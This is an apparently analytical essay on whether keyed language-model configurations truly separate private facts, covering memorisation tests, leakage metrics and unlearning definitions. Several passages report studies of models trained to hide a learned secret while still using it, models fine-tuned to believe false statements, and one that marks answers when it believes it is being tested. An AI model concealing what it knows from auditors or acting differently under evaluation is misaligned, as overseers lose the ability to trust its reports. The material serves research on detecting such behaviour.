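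FictionalQA is the most elaborate attempt at realism. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 "seed events", short premises that each had to use a given year and a few random words. GPT-4o expanded each premise into an outline of people, places, dates and causes, and wrote 15 documents from each outline: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It then wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in total.

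Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question twice, once from the question alone ("blind") and once with its document as well ("informed"). To keep only questions that depended on the document, they discarded any that GPT-4o answered correctly blind. After they also removed exact duplicates, 3,036 questions were left, about 40% of the original number. The informed attempt tests whether the document contains enough information to answer the question, but they didn't use it as a filter. GPT-4o had failed, even with the document, on 7 to 10% of the questions that a model later learned to answer in their main experiments.

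#### Better answers about unseen events

Kirchenbauer and colleagues then tested how independent their facts are. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the documents for about two thirds of the events and left out all the documents for the rest. Only 5% of the training text was fictional, and the remainder was ordinary web text. The model then answered four-option multiple-choice questions about both groups of events.

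| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents (1,984 questions) | 31.91% | 45.31% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out (1,052 questions) | 30.51% | 43.44% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events that were not in its training documents as on events that were. The final scores on the two sets of events differ by 1.9 points, about what chance alone would produce with this many questions. Training on web text alone gave no such improvement, so the fictional documents must have caused it. But the result provides almost no evidence that the model learned individual facts.

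The model scored above 25% before training, probably in part because some wrong choices were easy to rule out. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took the wrong choices from the answers to other questions and had a small model select ones that seemed to fit grammatically, but it often chose badly. One question is about who discovered a certain phenomenon, and "Thomas Bright" is the only person among the choices. The others are "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". The blind check couldn't catch this problem because GPT-4o had to supply its own answer without seeing the choices.

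"Western and Eastern" is an answer choice in nearly a third of the questions. The model initially got 183 of the questions about left-out events wrong and later got them right. In 54 of these cases, it had first chosen "Western and Eastern". It could have corrected those answers by learning that this phrase rarely suits a question about such a story, without learning anything about the events.

That still leaves most of the gain unexplained. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the left-out questions the model learned to answer did not share unusually many words or names with the training material. They conclude that the model mainly learned general patterns in the documents, though the slightly higher scores for the trained events may reflect some individual facts. They also suspect that documents about different events overlap more than they intended.

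This would be a serious problem in a test of a key. Suppose an attacker has the documents for two thirds of the events and fine-tunes the public configuration on them. These figures suggest that accuracy on the remaining third could rise by about 13 points even if the weights contained nothing about those events. A tester could easily mistake that rise for a leak unless they ran the same fine-tuning on a model without the secrets and saw the same rise.

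An attacker who fine-tunes the model on half of the biographies also teaches it general patterns, for instance that "She earns" comes before a dollar amount in a certain range. These patterns can raise the score only to about the level of guessing, which is 1 in 400,000 for a salary. Any score clearly above that must come from information about the person.

#### Choosing between templates and documents

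Templates can keep invented facts independent because each attribute is drawn without regard to the others. In the biographies, a doctor and a cleaner are equally likely to earn $83,472. A language model asked to write about a doctor would probably give her a typical doctor's salary. That would make the text more believable, but anyone who knew her profession could then narrow down the figure.

The argument for using generated documents is that restricted information rarely comes as four short sentences. Kirchenbauer and colleagues object that templates make text artificial and formulaic, which is true of the biographies. A company's secrets are more likely to be in manuals and messages, where the same fact appears in several places and in different words. A key that protects facts taught through templates has not yet been tested on that kind of material.

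Templates seem the better choice for a first test of whether a key can separate anything. Unrealistic facts limit how far a result applies, but if a model can infer some of the facts from others, the result itself is hard to interpret.

As a compromise, a program can choose the facts and a language model can write the text around them. Allen-Zhu and Li did this in a second version of their biographies, giving Llama each person's six attributes and rejecting any text that left one out. The attributes are still as random as before, but Llama adds other details, such as that Anya Briar Forger is an avid reader who loves travelling. A tester can leave these details out of the score, but still has to check that they don't give away a scored attribute.

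## Reciting a text and knowing a fact

El Feghali and colleagues gave the 180-million-parameter TLM a biography test every 50 steps during fine-tuning. Exact match rose to 100% in the keyed configuration and stayed at zero in the public configuration. Guessing would get only about 0.5% of the prompts right, so it can't explain the keyed score.

The keyed configuration has clearly learned something, but the score alone doesn't show whether it has learned Alice's salary as a fact or can only complete a text about her. Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memorisation. In verbatim memorisation, a model given the beginning of a training text produces the rest exactly. In fact memorisation, a model can answer questions about something it has seen only in documents. In stylistic memorisation, the form is right but the content is wrong, as when a model gives Alice a plausible salary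 that isn't hers. Exact match rules out stylistic memorisation, but it can't separate the other two here because every prompt in the biography test is the beginning of a training text.

### How often the model saw each text

The training settings confirm that fine-tuning went through the dataset's 9,600 biographies 27 times, since eight chips each processed eight texts in each of 4,050 steps, for a total of 259,200 texts. The model was therefore trained on each person's salary 648 times and on each order of the statements about that person 27 times.

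Heavy repetition favours recitation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept fictional documents to 5% of the training text in their main experiments. When they tried batches with 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed to memorise the documents word for word, with no visible period of more general learning. Even at 5%, the models generalised only early in training. In fewer than five passes, they got better at predicting related documents that they had not trained on, but they got worse again with longer training.

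El Feghali and colleagues' private text consisted entirely of biographies, and public text entered only through the KL term. The comparison with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' work is loose because their documents are long and varied, while four fixed sentences contain much less that a model could learn in a general way.

### What the prompt contains

Each of the six prompts for Alice's salary gives her name, profession, age and hobby before ending with "She earns". Her name, profession and hobby are each unique in the dataset, so any one of them is enough to identify her. The model could have learned that the person who enjoys swimming earns $83,472 without using her name.

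Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2023 that models do take shortcuts of this kind. They had a trained model read biographies and, just before each of the six attributes appeared, used a simple classifier to try to read all six from the model's internal numbers. For models trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the first token of the employer's name only about 2% of the time at earlier points, but nearly always just before the employer appeared. The model had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta", so it couldn't recall the employer from the name alone.

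The shuffling in the TLM data works against this shortcut. In six of the 24 orders the salary comes first, so the text opens with "Alice earns $83,472" and only the name precedes the salary. Training included such an opening 6 × 27 = 162 times for each person. Since training reduces the loss at every position in the text, it should teach the model to connect the salary with the name. The published score doesn't measure how well the model learned this connection, because it counts only the last statement in each text.

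The easiest test would be to prompt the model with only "Alice earns", which requires no new training. A correct answer would show that the name is enough for the model to give the salary. But because a training text begins with the same words, it would not show that the model can give the salary in other wording.

To test whether the model knows the fact or only recites the text, the tester needs a paraphrase, such as "Alice's annual pay comes to". A third control is to leave some orders out of training. El Feghali and colleagues could drop the six orders that end with the salary, fine-tune again in about half an hour, and test with those six. The model would still have been trained on each sentence pattern, but never on the whole prompt. They report none of these controls.

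A prompt with conflicting clues would also help show which clues the model relies on. For example, it could combine Alice's name with the profession and hobby of someone else, a cleaner who plays chess. If the model gives Alice's salary, it relies on the name, and if it gives the cleaner's, it relies on the profession and hobby.

### Harder tests of a learned fact

Continuation is the easiest of several tests that a tester could run on Alice's salary.

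| Test | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | "… She enjoys swimming. She earns" | Finish a training text |
| Paraphrase | "Alice's annual pay comes to" | Recall the value in new wording |
| Question | "What is Alice's salary?" | Recall it in a different kind of text |
| Reversed question | "Who earns $83,472?" | Go from the value to the person |
| Two-step inference | "Does Alice earn more than $80,000?" | Recall the value and then work with it |
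| Use in a task | "Write to Alice's bank to confirm her income" | Notice that the value is needed and supply it |

The order is approximate, because a model can fail a reversed question and still use the same fact sensibly in a task. But success at continuation doesn't guarantee success at any of the other tests, and experiments have found large gaps between them.

#### From continuation to questions

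The clearest evidence on question answering comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained models with 124 million parameters, not much smaller than the TLM, for 540 passes over 100,000 invented biographies. By then the models predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The models could learn the question format from the first half, but had to take the answers about the second half from the biographies.

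| Biographies of each person | Correct answers to questions |
|---|---|
| One, with the statements in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the statements in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five random orders of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five different wordings in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Most of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which the model got right 33% of the time. The birth date always came straight after the name, so it was the only attribute the model had learned to predict from the name alone. A model with 682 million parameters did no better on the questions after 1,350 passes through the fixed biographies, although it was trained on each person's biography about twice as often as the TLM was.

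The third row, with one set of sentences in several orders, is the closest match to the TLM's training data. Right after the name, the classifier could identify the first token of an attribute in 58 to 99% of cases, depending on the attribute. The TLM data have 24 orders instead of five, which is encouraging.

Two differences between the studies make it hard to apply the 70% figure to the TLM. El Feghali and colleagues taught the facts by changing only 5% of the weights, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained whole models from scratch. But the TLM had already been trained on 18 billion tokens of web text, in which many real people are described in many different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also helped models answer questions about others who had only one. The keyed configuration would probably answer a fair share of questions about the 400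 people, but nobody has published the score.

The tester would first need to prepare the model, because the 180-million-parameter TLM has had no training in answering questions and might fail "What is Alice's salary?" for that reason alone. The tester could copy Allen-Zhu and Li's design by fine-tuning the keyed configuration on questions about 200 of the people and testing it on the other 200. Another option is the larger, 650-million-parameter TLM. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned its keyed configuration on a set of instructions, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with reference responses, rose from about 50% to over 85% within 500 steps. That model had not learned the biographies, but teaching one keyed configuration both the biographies and how to follow instructions would allow a tester to ask ordinary questions.

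It would also help to ask the same question with the person's biography in the prompt. If the model still fails, the problem is the question format, and the failure is not evidence about its memory. Park and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a 2025 paper, "New News", using 75 hypothetical news articles and 375 questions. According to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, "New News" studied the gap between what models learn from fine-tuning and what they can do with the same news in the prompt, and proposed changes to fine-tuning that narrow it.

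The timing of the two kinds of memorisation matters too. Zucchet and colleagues, also in 2025, reused Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies and tracked the models' knowledge throughout training. El Feghali and colleagues already measure continuation every 50 steps. If they also scored name-only prompts and questions at those steps, the curves would show whether the model learns to recite first and to answer only later, or never.

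Results on FictionalQA also suggest that memorising fixed wording does not guarantee learning the facts. GPT-4o wrote the dataset's documents from outlines of invented facts, called fact sheets. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models trained on the sheets memorised them almost at once, with a training loss near zero, but improved less on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the documents. A person, by contrast, would probably learn the facts fastest from the sheets.

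They point out that the fact sheets were also the smallest training set. They used about two thirds of only 100 sheets, so the models went through them far more often than through the documents. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of format from that of repetition. Most of the improvement from the documents also appeared on questions about events that were not in the training text. Compared with the documents, then, the fact sheets may have taught the models less about how such stories usually go, rather than fewer facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's results are better evidence, because guessing and general patterns contribute little to most of their scores.

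#### Reversed questions and inferences

In a companion paper from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li asked their models to name a person given that person's attributes, for instance to say who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. Accuracy was close to zero regardless of training method, data or model size, unless the training text gave the attributes before the name. They note that a concurrent study by Berglund and colleagues found much the same and called it the "reversal curse".

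The TLM biographies always begin with the name, so the keyed configuration would very probably fail to complete "The person who earns $83,472 is" with the right name. It might still recall the person's hobby from the salary, because the shuffled texts contain those two facts in both orders. A payroll officer trying to trace a payment of $83,472 might therefore learn only that the recipient enjoys swimming. This limitation would come from how language models learn in general, not from a fault in the key.

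Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models have difficulty working with facts they can recall. One test asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The models could name everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy and had trained on 25,000 examples of the even-or-odd question. They still failed on people who weren't in those examples unless they first wrote down the month. When the models had to compare two people on an attribute with 100 possible values, their accuracy was barely above guessing, even after 2.5 million examples.

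Some models could give a full date of birth but not the year alone. In the biographies the year comes after the month and day, and the models apparently needed to write those first. For Alice, the equivalent would be a question about the last digit of her salary.

GPT-4 had trouble when it had to retrieve a fact from its weights and use it in a single step. Arithmetic wasn't the cause, since GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt was even without writing the sum down. Writing the fact down first solves the problem, because the model can then use it from the text. So once a keyed configuration has written "Alice earns $83,472", it needs no more private knowledge to compare her salary with $80,000.

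These findings are three years old, though Allen-Zhu and Li repeated some of the tests on GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024 and still found failures. Newer models did better in a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, which included reversed questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recalled most of the facts they had encoded, even without intermediate steps. But those facts came from Wikipedia, and web text often repeats such facts in different wordings and directions. Alice's salary appears in one sentence pattern, after her name, so the older results on invented people are probably a better guide to her case.

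#### Facts that a model uses unprompted

In the last test in the table, nobody asks the model for the fact. Some of the best evidence about this case comes from experiments that fine-tune a model to treat a false statement as true. In a method Wang and colleagues described in 2025, one language model writes many documents that take the statement for granted, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and the researchers then fine-tune another model on them.

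Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method on Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost 400 times the size of the smaller TLM. They tested 24 false statements, usually training a separate model for each. One was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. They asked the model trained on this statement to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false statement or the true one.

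The fine-tuned models generally used the false statements in all three kinds of test, and most kept using them when challenged. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, the rate of false answers fell only slightly. Four rounds of argument with another model changed little for most statements. A payroll model would need some of this stability, since it would be of little use if it changed its answer about Alice's salary whenever a user asked whether it was sure.

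Statements that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Nothing in a model's earlier training contradicts Alice's salary, so the closest comparison is with Slocum and colleagues' statements about events after the model's training data ended. Those statements were stable, but they are weak evidence of learning because the original model often preferred the false version too. The real events were surprising, so it was more plausible that they hadn't happened. Alice's salary would avoid this problem, because no model would arrive at $83,472 by judging what is plausible.

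The training text also differed greatly from the biographies. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for a single statement, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, whereas each of Alice's attributes appears in 24 arrangements of the same four sentences. They found that the models applied a statement so widely largely because the documents were varied, and that fine-tuning on paraphrases of one description worked less well. Their results therefore give little reason to expect the biographies to have the same effect. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used 164,470 documents about an invented family of models that mark their answers with "§" when they believe someone is testing them. The fine-tuned model began to do this itself, though later training stages also reinforced the habit.

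Putting the fact in the prompt instead avoids training a model for each new fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model to act on whatever statement appears in a special tag in its prompt. They compared it with 25 models that each learned one statement from 10,000 documents. A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the statement without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, so repeating the prompt did not count.

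The single model did nearly as well as the separately trained ones on questions that required several steps of reasoning from the statement, except those about events after the training data ended. But it abandoned the statement more often than they did when the user said that authoritative sources disagreed. Facts fine-tuned into the weights therefore seem to withstand contradiction better than facts in a prompt, even after training designed to make the model believe the prompt.

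The models that had each learned one false statement held to it firmly, but they also lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones when Sutradhar and Roger asked them about examples such as the invented "Ondari River". The prompt-based model kept most of this ability. The other models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so those tests did not reveal the damage. Training a keyed configuration on 400 fictitious people could have a similar effect. El Feghali and colleagues check general ability mainly through the average loss on public text, which might not reveal it either.

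### Storage as the aim

El Feghali and colleagues could reply that they didn't set out to show all this. They conclude from the biography test that the tier parameters can "store precise factual knowledge", and continuation is enough to show that these parameters can store exact content. Private fine-tuning changed no other weights, so the information that Alice earns $83,472 can only have entered through the tier parameters, even if the model needs the frozen weights to produce it. Whether the model finds the salary through her name or her hobby doesn't affect that conclusion.

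The reply is sound, and for some secrets an authorised user also needs only exact recitation. A password is useful in only one form, and a user who wants a copy of a confidential document doesn't need the model to reason about it. But the clinic's doctors and nurses would ask questions in their own words and expect the model to mention a patient's allergy when it mattered. The biography test doesn't show that a keyed configuration can do that.

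It is a light test even of storage. At the estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, the nine million tier parameters could hold about 18 million bits, and the biographies contain at most about 16,800 bits, roughly a thousandth of that capacity. At the later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the fraction is about one in 2,000.

Both estimates are for whole models. The tier parameters may hold less, because they make up a small share of the network, the weights around them are frozen, and the KL term limits how they can change. But even at a hundredth of the lower estimate, they would have room for over 4,000 people at 42 bits each. At the full 2 bits per parameter, they would have room for about 430,000.

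Key size may begin to matter when there is more material to learn. When El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the 180-million-parameter TLM on two billion tokens of Spanish, the model reached a lower loss with larger keys. Larger keys may have more capacity, or training may just work better when it can change more weights. The biographies could help distinguish these explanations, because a tester can calculate how many bits they contain and add people until recall with the key begins to fail.

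The present recipe would need changes first, because it would soon run out of names, professions and hobbies. With 430,000 people, there would not even be enough salaries to give everyone a different one. The tester would also have to keep measuring the public configuration as the number of people grew, since storing more facts would probably require larger changes to weights that both configurations use.

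## What zero recall without the key shows

El Feghali and colleagues tested the public configuration about 80 times during fine-tuning. Its exact-match score was zero each time, so no leak appeared partway through training and then faded.

The score is lower than the roughly 0.4% that a model could get by guessing ages. A score that small would be hard to see on a graph that runs to 100%, but the public configuration probably doesn't guess ages. Its training doesn't reward it for completing biographies, and web text seldom continues "She is" with a number. Greedy decoding is more likely to produce something like "She is a member of". A model that doesn't answer in the right form scores zero even if it ranks Alice's true age above every other age.

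### Absent, unused or withheld

A model can fail to give Alice's salary for three reasons. The salary may be absent from the weights. It may be in the weights, but the public configuration doesn't use it in its computation. Or the model may retrieve the salary internally but have learned not to output it.

The salary can't be absent from a TLM, because applying the key brings it back. The key contains only positions, and El Feghali and colleagues drew it at random before pretraining, so it can't have supplied the figure. The information that distinguishes $83,472 from other amounts must have entered the weights during fine-tuning, in a form that someone with the key can use.

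The public configuration is unlikely to be withholding the answer, because nothing in the training would have taught it to. The KL term only trains it to keep its predictions on ordinary text unchanged. But the password model SudoLM and the scrambling method K-OTG directly train a refusal or a block marker, so zero recall from either could come from a model that still retrieves the answer.

Models can learn to use a fact while denying that they know it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to do this. One family learned the user's gender from about 500 questions and answers that made sense only for a man or only for a woman. Another learned a secret word and gave hints about it. The third followed an encoded instruction. The training also included attempts to extract the secret, which taught the models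 to conceal it.

Cywiński and colleagues first checked that the fine-tuned models had learned the user's gender. On two-option questions whose answers depended on it, the original model scored near chance, while the fine-tuned models did about as well as a model given the gender in its prompt. When asked for the gender directly, the fine-tuned models usually answered that they did not know it. A test using only direct questions would therefore have shown little difference between them and a model that had never learned it.

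The researchers then gave a smaller model, the auditor, different kinds of help and measured how often it guessed the secret. The most effective methods were starting the secret-keeping model's reply for it and having it write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor guessed the gender and the encoded instruction correctly more than 90% of the time, but the secret word much less often. Reading the model's internal numbers also helped, but less. The same readings from the original model generally gave the auditor no advantage, so the signal came from the fine-tuning. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

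These models are deliberately simple, and Cywiński and colleagues note that ordinary conversation might also have uncovered their secrets. Still, the study shows that a model's failure to reveal a fact is poor evidence that it lacks the fact. The study also makes the biography test look somewhat better, because the prompt "She earns" already starts the answer. Zero recall on that prompt is therefore better evidence against withholding than a refusal to answer "What is Alice's salary?" would be.

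Searching for the exact secret can also miss a leak when the secret is in the prompt. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) gave eight models a secret number and asked for it in five increasingly aggressive ways. All 160 requests failed, but programs that analysed the models' other output could detect the number's influence. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five frontier models a secret word to keep out of their writing. The word never appeared, but the topics, imagery and settings revealed it at rates of up to 79%. When told to actively hide the word, the models steered away from it so strongly that the avoidance was detectable. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models mostly told the same few jokes regardless of the secret.

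The public prompt doesn't contain Alice's salary, so the TLM has less opportunity for this kind of leak than a model with the secret in its prompt. But exact match is just as narrow a test for a salary as for a secret word. If the public configuration printed "$83,000", it would score zero but still reveal to a stranger roughly what Alice earns.

The best explanation for the TLM's zero recall without the key is that the salary is in the weights but the public configuration doesn't use it. However, both configurations share all their weights, so the changes that taught the keyed configuration Alice's salary may also have made it slightly more probable in the public one.

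### How much the weights could reveal

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget something, gives a strict definition of absence. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If a method has really removed this fact, the weights should be what they would have been if the year were 1949, apart from the randomness of training.

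Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(W; F) = H(F) − H(F | W).

W stands for the weights and F for the facts. H(F) is the uncertainty about the facts, roughly 16,000 bits for the 400 biographies. H(F | W) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has examined the weights with unlimited computing power. Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. The salaries fit that description well.

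By this definition, weights can contain no information about a fact and still let someone with a key recover it. Suppose the secret is the last digit of Alice's salary, 2, and the key is a random digit, 7. The developer publishes the last digit of their sum, 9. Anyone with the key can subtract 7 and get 2. Without the key, all ten digits remain equally likely, so the published 9 has zero mutual information with the secret. But a key shorter than the secret can't hide it completely. If the developer uses the same 7 to hide a second digit, the difference between the two published digits reveals the difference between the two secret ones.

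The same reasoning gives a lower bound for a TLM, which El Feghali and colleagues do not derive. Let K be the key, and suppose that the weights and the key together determine the facts, so that H(F | W, K) = 0. Then

H(F) = I(W; F) + I(K; F | W).

The last term is what the key adds for someone who already has the weights. It can't exceed the information in the key itself, H(K), so

I(W; F) ≥ H(F) − H(K).

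El Feghali and colleagues estimate the size of a key by taking the logarithm of the number of possible keys with the same number of swaps. For the 180-million-parameter model, this gives 5.85 KiB, or about 47,900 bits. The figure is an upper limit because the count includes swaps within a layer, which they don't use. The biographies come to about 2 KiB, so the lower bound on mutual information is negative, which is uninformative because mutual information can't be negative. By this estimate, the key is large enough to hide all 400 biographies completely, but there is no proof that it does.

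The margin may be smaller than these figures suggest. The same paper lists 878 neuron swaps and 2 head swaps for a key to this model. By the paper's formula, such a key would take up only 2 to 3 KiB for any plausible number of neurons in the model. The two figures may describe different keys. The bound is uninformative in either case, but only barely so with the smaller key.

The bound does limit how much of a larger secret the key can hide. If the restricted material contained 1 MiB of unpredictable information, a 5.85 KiB key could hide at most 0.6% of it, and the weights alone would have to contain the rest. At 2 bits per parameter, the tier parameters could hold about twice that much. The gap between key size and capacity widens with scale. El Feghali and colleagues estimate a key of 266 KiB for a model with 100 billion parameters, whose tier parameters could hold more than 1 GiB at the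 same rate.

The derivation assumes that someone with the weights and the key can work out all the facts. The biography test doesn't quite establish this, because each prompt supplies three of a person's four attributes. Perfect recall shows only that the weights and the key determine each salary for someone who already knows the person's profession, age and hobby, which accounts for about 7,400 bits. Counting all four attributes would require showing that the model, when given the key, can recall them from the name alone, and El Feghali and colleagues don't report this control.

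#### Information that nobody can compute

Complete hiding also seems unlikely for a reason unrelated to size. It requires that the weights contain little information about the key, and a TLM's weights probably contain a great deal. Pretraining makes the keyed configuration fluent in English, while random swaps damage a model that has not trained with them. Someone with unlimited time could therefore try every key on ordinary English text and keep the ones that worked best. If several nearly identical keys did equally well, they could look for the one that lets the model complete biographies with near certainty. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it suggests that most of the information is present in the weights, in Deeb and Roger's sense.

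That doesn't make the information obtainable in practice, because the number of possible keys has thousands of digits and nobody could try them all, even at a millisecond each. The same is true of ordinary encryption. A long file encrypted with a 256-bit key still contains nearly all the information in the original, and an unlimited search would in principle find it. People rely on such encryption because no one knows a practical way to do the search.

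Deeb and Roger accept that removal is a stronger property than safety requires. They prefer it as a target because it is hard to be sure that information is inaccessible, and in their tests, training on some supposedly forgotten facts often brought back others. Standard ciphers have withstood decades of attempts to break them, whereas El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof for their keys and have tried only a few attacks. A public score of zero is little evidence of how the keys would withstand better attacks, since it measures what the model prints when nobody is attacking it.

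### Measures finer than exact match

Even without an attack, the public configuration could know more than its score suggests. Suppose, for simplicity, that each digit of Alice's salary is one token, and that the public configuration gives every correct digit a probability of 0.30 and some wrong digit 0.31. Greedy decoding goes wrong at the first digit, and exact match is zero. But the probability of the full salary is

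0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0024,

or about 1 in 400, when an even guess would have 1 chance in 400,000. A user who let the model pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and asked 1,000 times, would have a 91% chance of seeing the true salary at least once.

In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, greedy decoding would have missed the number 281265017, even though the model assigned the full number a probability of at least about 1 in 25,000. A uniform random guess would have a one in a billion chance of being right.

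#### Repeated sampling

*Leak@k* (2025) reports that most tests of unlearning still use greedy decoding. It also gives an example of how sampling can set off a leak. Once the model happens to sample the first sensitive token, "1", it becomes much more confident about the sensitive ones that follow.

*Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compares greedy decoding with random sampling on text that models had memorised in training. Greedy decoding extracted more than any random method with one attempt per text, but the random methods overtook it after 3 to 81 samples, all but one of them within about 20. An attacker who sampled 20 times would therefore usually extract more than a greedy test had found.

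Anyone with a TLM's weights can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling. El Feghali and colleagues do something similar for Spanish by reporting loss instead of exact match. Over four billion tokens of private fine-tuning, the public configuration of their 650-million-parameter model showed no improvement on Spanish text. This is better evidence of separation than zero recall under greedy decoding, because even a small rise in the probability of the right words would have lowered the loss. They could plot the same loss curve for the digits of the 400 salaries.

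A suitable control for the salary curve would be a second copy of the pretrained TLM, fine-tuned on the same names and sentences but with newly drawn ages, professions, hobbies and salaries. If the first copy's public configuration gives the true salaries a higher probability than the second's does, on average over the 400 people, the difference must come from the facts themselves. The public configuration before private fine-tuning would be a weaker control, because fine-tuning on biographies might teach the public configuration that a dollar amount follows "She earns", which would raise the probability of every salary, true or not.

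#### Rank among the alternatives

Ranking the true salary against other possible salaries doesn't require a second model. Because El Feghali and colleagues drew the salaries at random, a public configuration with no information about them is equally likely to put the true one anywhere in the ranking. This holds even if the model assigns much higher probability to certain amounts, such as round ones.

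Carlini and colleagues' exposure turns the rank into bits. Scoring all 400,001 possible salaries for every person would be slow, but they show that a random sample is enough for an estimate:

exposure ≈ −log₂(share of sampled alternatives that are at least as probable as the true one).

Suppose the tester samples 10,000 salaries and the public configuration assigns 25 of them at least as high a probability as $83,472. The share is 0.0025, so the exposure is 8.6 bits out of a possible 18.6. An exposure that high happens by chance once in 400 times, and the test covers 400 people, so one of them should score that high by luck. It would be strong evidence of a leak if the person had been chosen in advance.

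Average exposure across everyone tested is a much more sensitive measure. With no leak, the expected average is 1.44 bits, and the average in a test of 400 people should fall between about 1.3 and 1.6 bits 95% of the time. An average of 1.7 bits would therefore suggest that the public configuration had learned something about the salaries, even if it never came close to printing one.

Carlini and colleagues used exposure in this way on Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. They added canaries made of random words to the training data, millions of users' emails. Canaries that made up about one in a billion training sequences showed no measurable exposure. One that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, meaning only about one in 1,000 alternative phrases was at least as probable. The model was still very unlikely to suggest it, and an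 exact-match test would have scored zero. Google could use the measurements to limit how much the model learned from any small group of users.

Multiple choice is a cruder form of ranking. Deeb and Roger ran their unlearning methods on plain text but tested the models with multiple-choice questions, so that a model that had unlearned only one format wouldn't appear to have lost the facts. The small TLM probably couldn't answer a question with lettered options, but the tester could instead compare the probabilities it gives to four completions of "She earns", one with the true salary and three with salaries drawn at random. Chance is 25%, and with 400 people a score above about 29% would suggest a leak. This test is much easier to explain than exposure, but it discards information, because a true salary that is slightly more probable than three alternatives scores the same as one that is more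 probable than 400,000.

#### The worst case

If the public configuration fully leaked one person's salary and nothing about anyone else, the average exposure would rise by only 0.04 bits, well within chance variation. The tester should therefore report the highest exposure as well as the average. With no leak, there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 400 people has an exposure above 14 bits, so a single fully leaked salary, at 18.6 bits, would stand out.

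*DOMBA* makes the same objection to averages, because an attacker can look for prompts that make a model behave very differently from normal. Its method trains two models on different parts of an organisation's restricted documents and combines their predictions during generation, so that a token gets a high probability only if both models give it one. Information that only one model has learned should then rarely appear in the output.

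To test this, the paper defines a measure called "token exposure", which differs from Carlini and colleagues' measure. Suppose one model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first token's probability is only 1.4 times as high in the second model. But in that model it is 97 times as likely as each of the other tokens, compared with 7 times in the first model. To account for this, token exposure divides the token's probability in each model by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities, then takes the ratio of the two results. In this example, the first token's exposure is about 7.2.

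The paper reports both the 99th percentile of token exposure and the maximum. Results for an earlier method, SUBMIX, show why both are necessary. In the main test, its 99th percentile was 5 on recipes and 17 on film reviews, but its highest value in any run was about 85,000. DOMBA's highest value was below 5. For a TLM, the tester could compare the public configuration before and after private fine-tuning at every digit of every salary and report the largest change.

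Three further measures cover likely secrets, such as the names of a film's cast or the distinctive ingredients of a dish. The table compares DOMBA with a single model trained on all the data without protection. Each cell gives the result for recipes first and film reviews second.

| Measure | Value with no leak | Unprotected model | DOMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on secret phrases (higher is safer) | No fixed value | 15 / 62 | 74 / 1,127 |
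| Chance of scoring a real secret above a false one | 0.5 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.54 / 0.62 |
| Canary score | About 1 | 14.5 / 28.0 | 2.9 / 2.4 |

In the middle row, an attacker measures how much more probable a phrase is under the tested model than under a reference model, and takes a high ratio as a sign that the phrase is secret. Each canary is a sequence of seven random words that appears 30 times in the training data, and its score is the exposure metric from Carlini and colleagues.

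DOMBA leaks far less than the unprotected model, but it still leaks a little on both measures that have a fixed value for no leakage. The DOMBA paper argues that canary scores this low are of no practical use for extraction, which seems right. An exact-match test would probably have given zero and missed the remaining leak. El Feghali and colleagues score the biographies by exact match and partial match, but both count only the tokens that greedy decoding picks, so the TLM could leak as much as DOMBA, or more, without either score showing it.

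### What 400 people can establish

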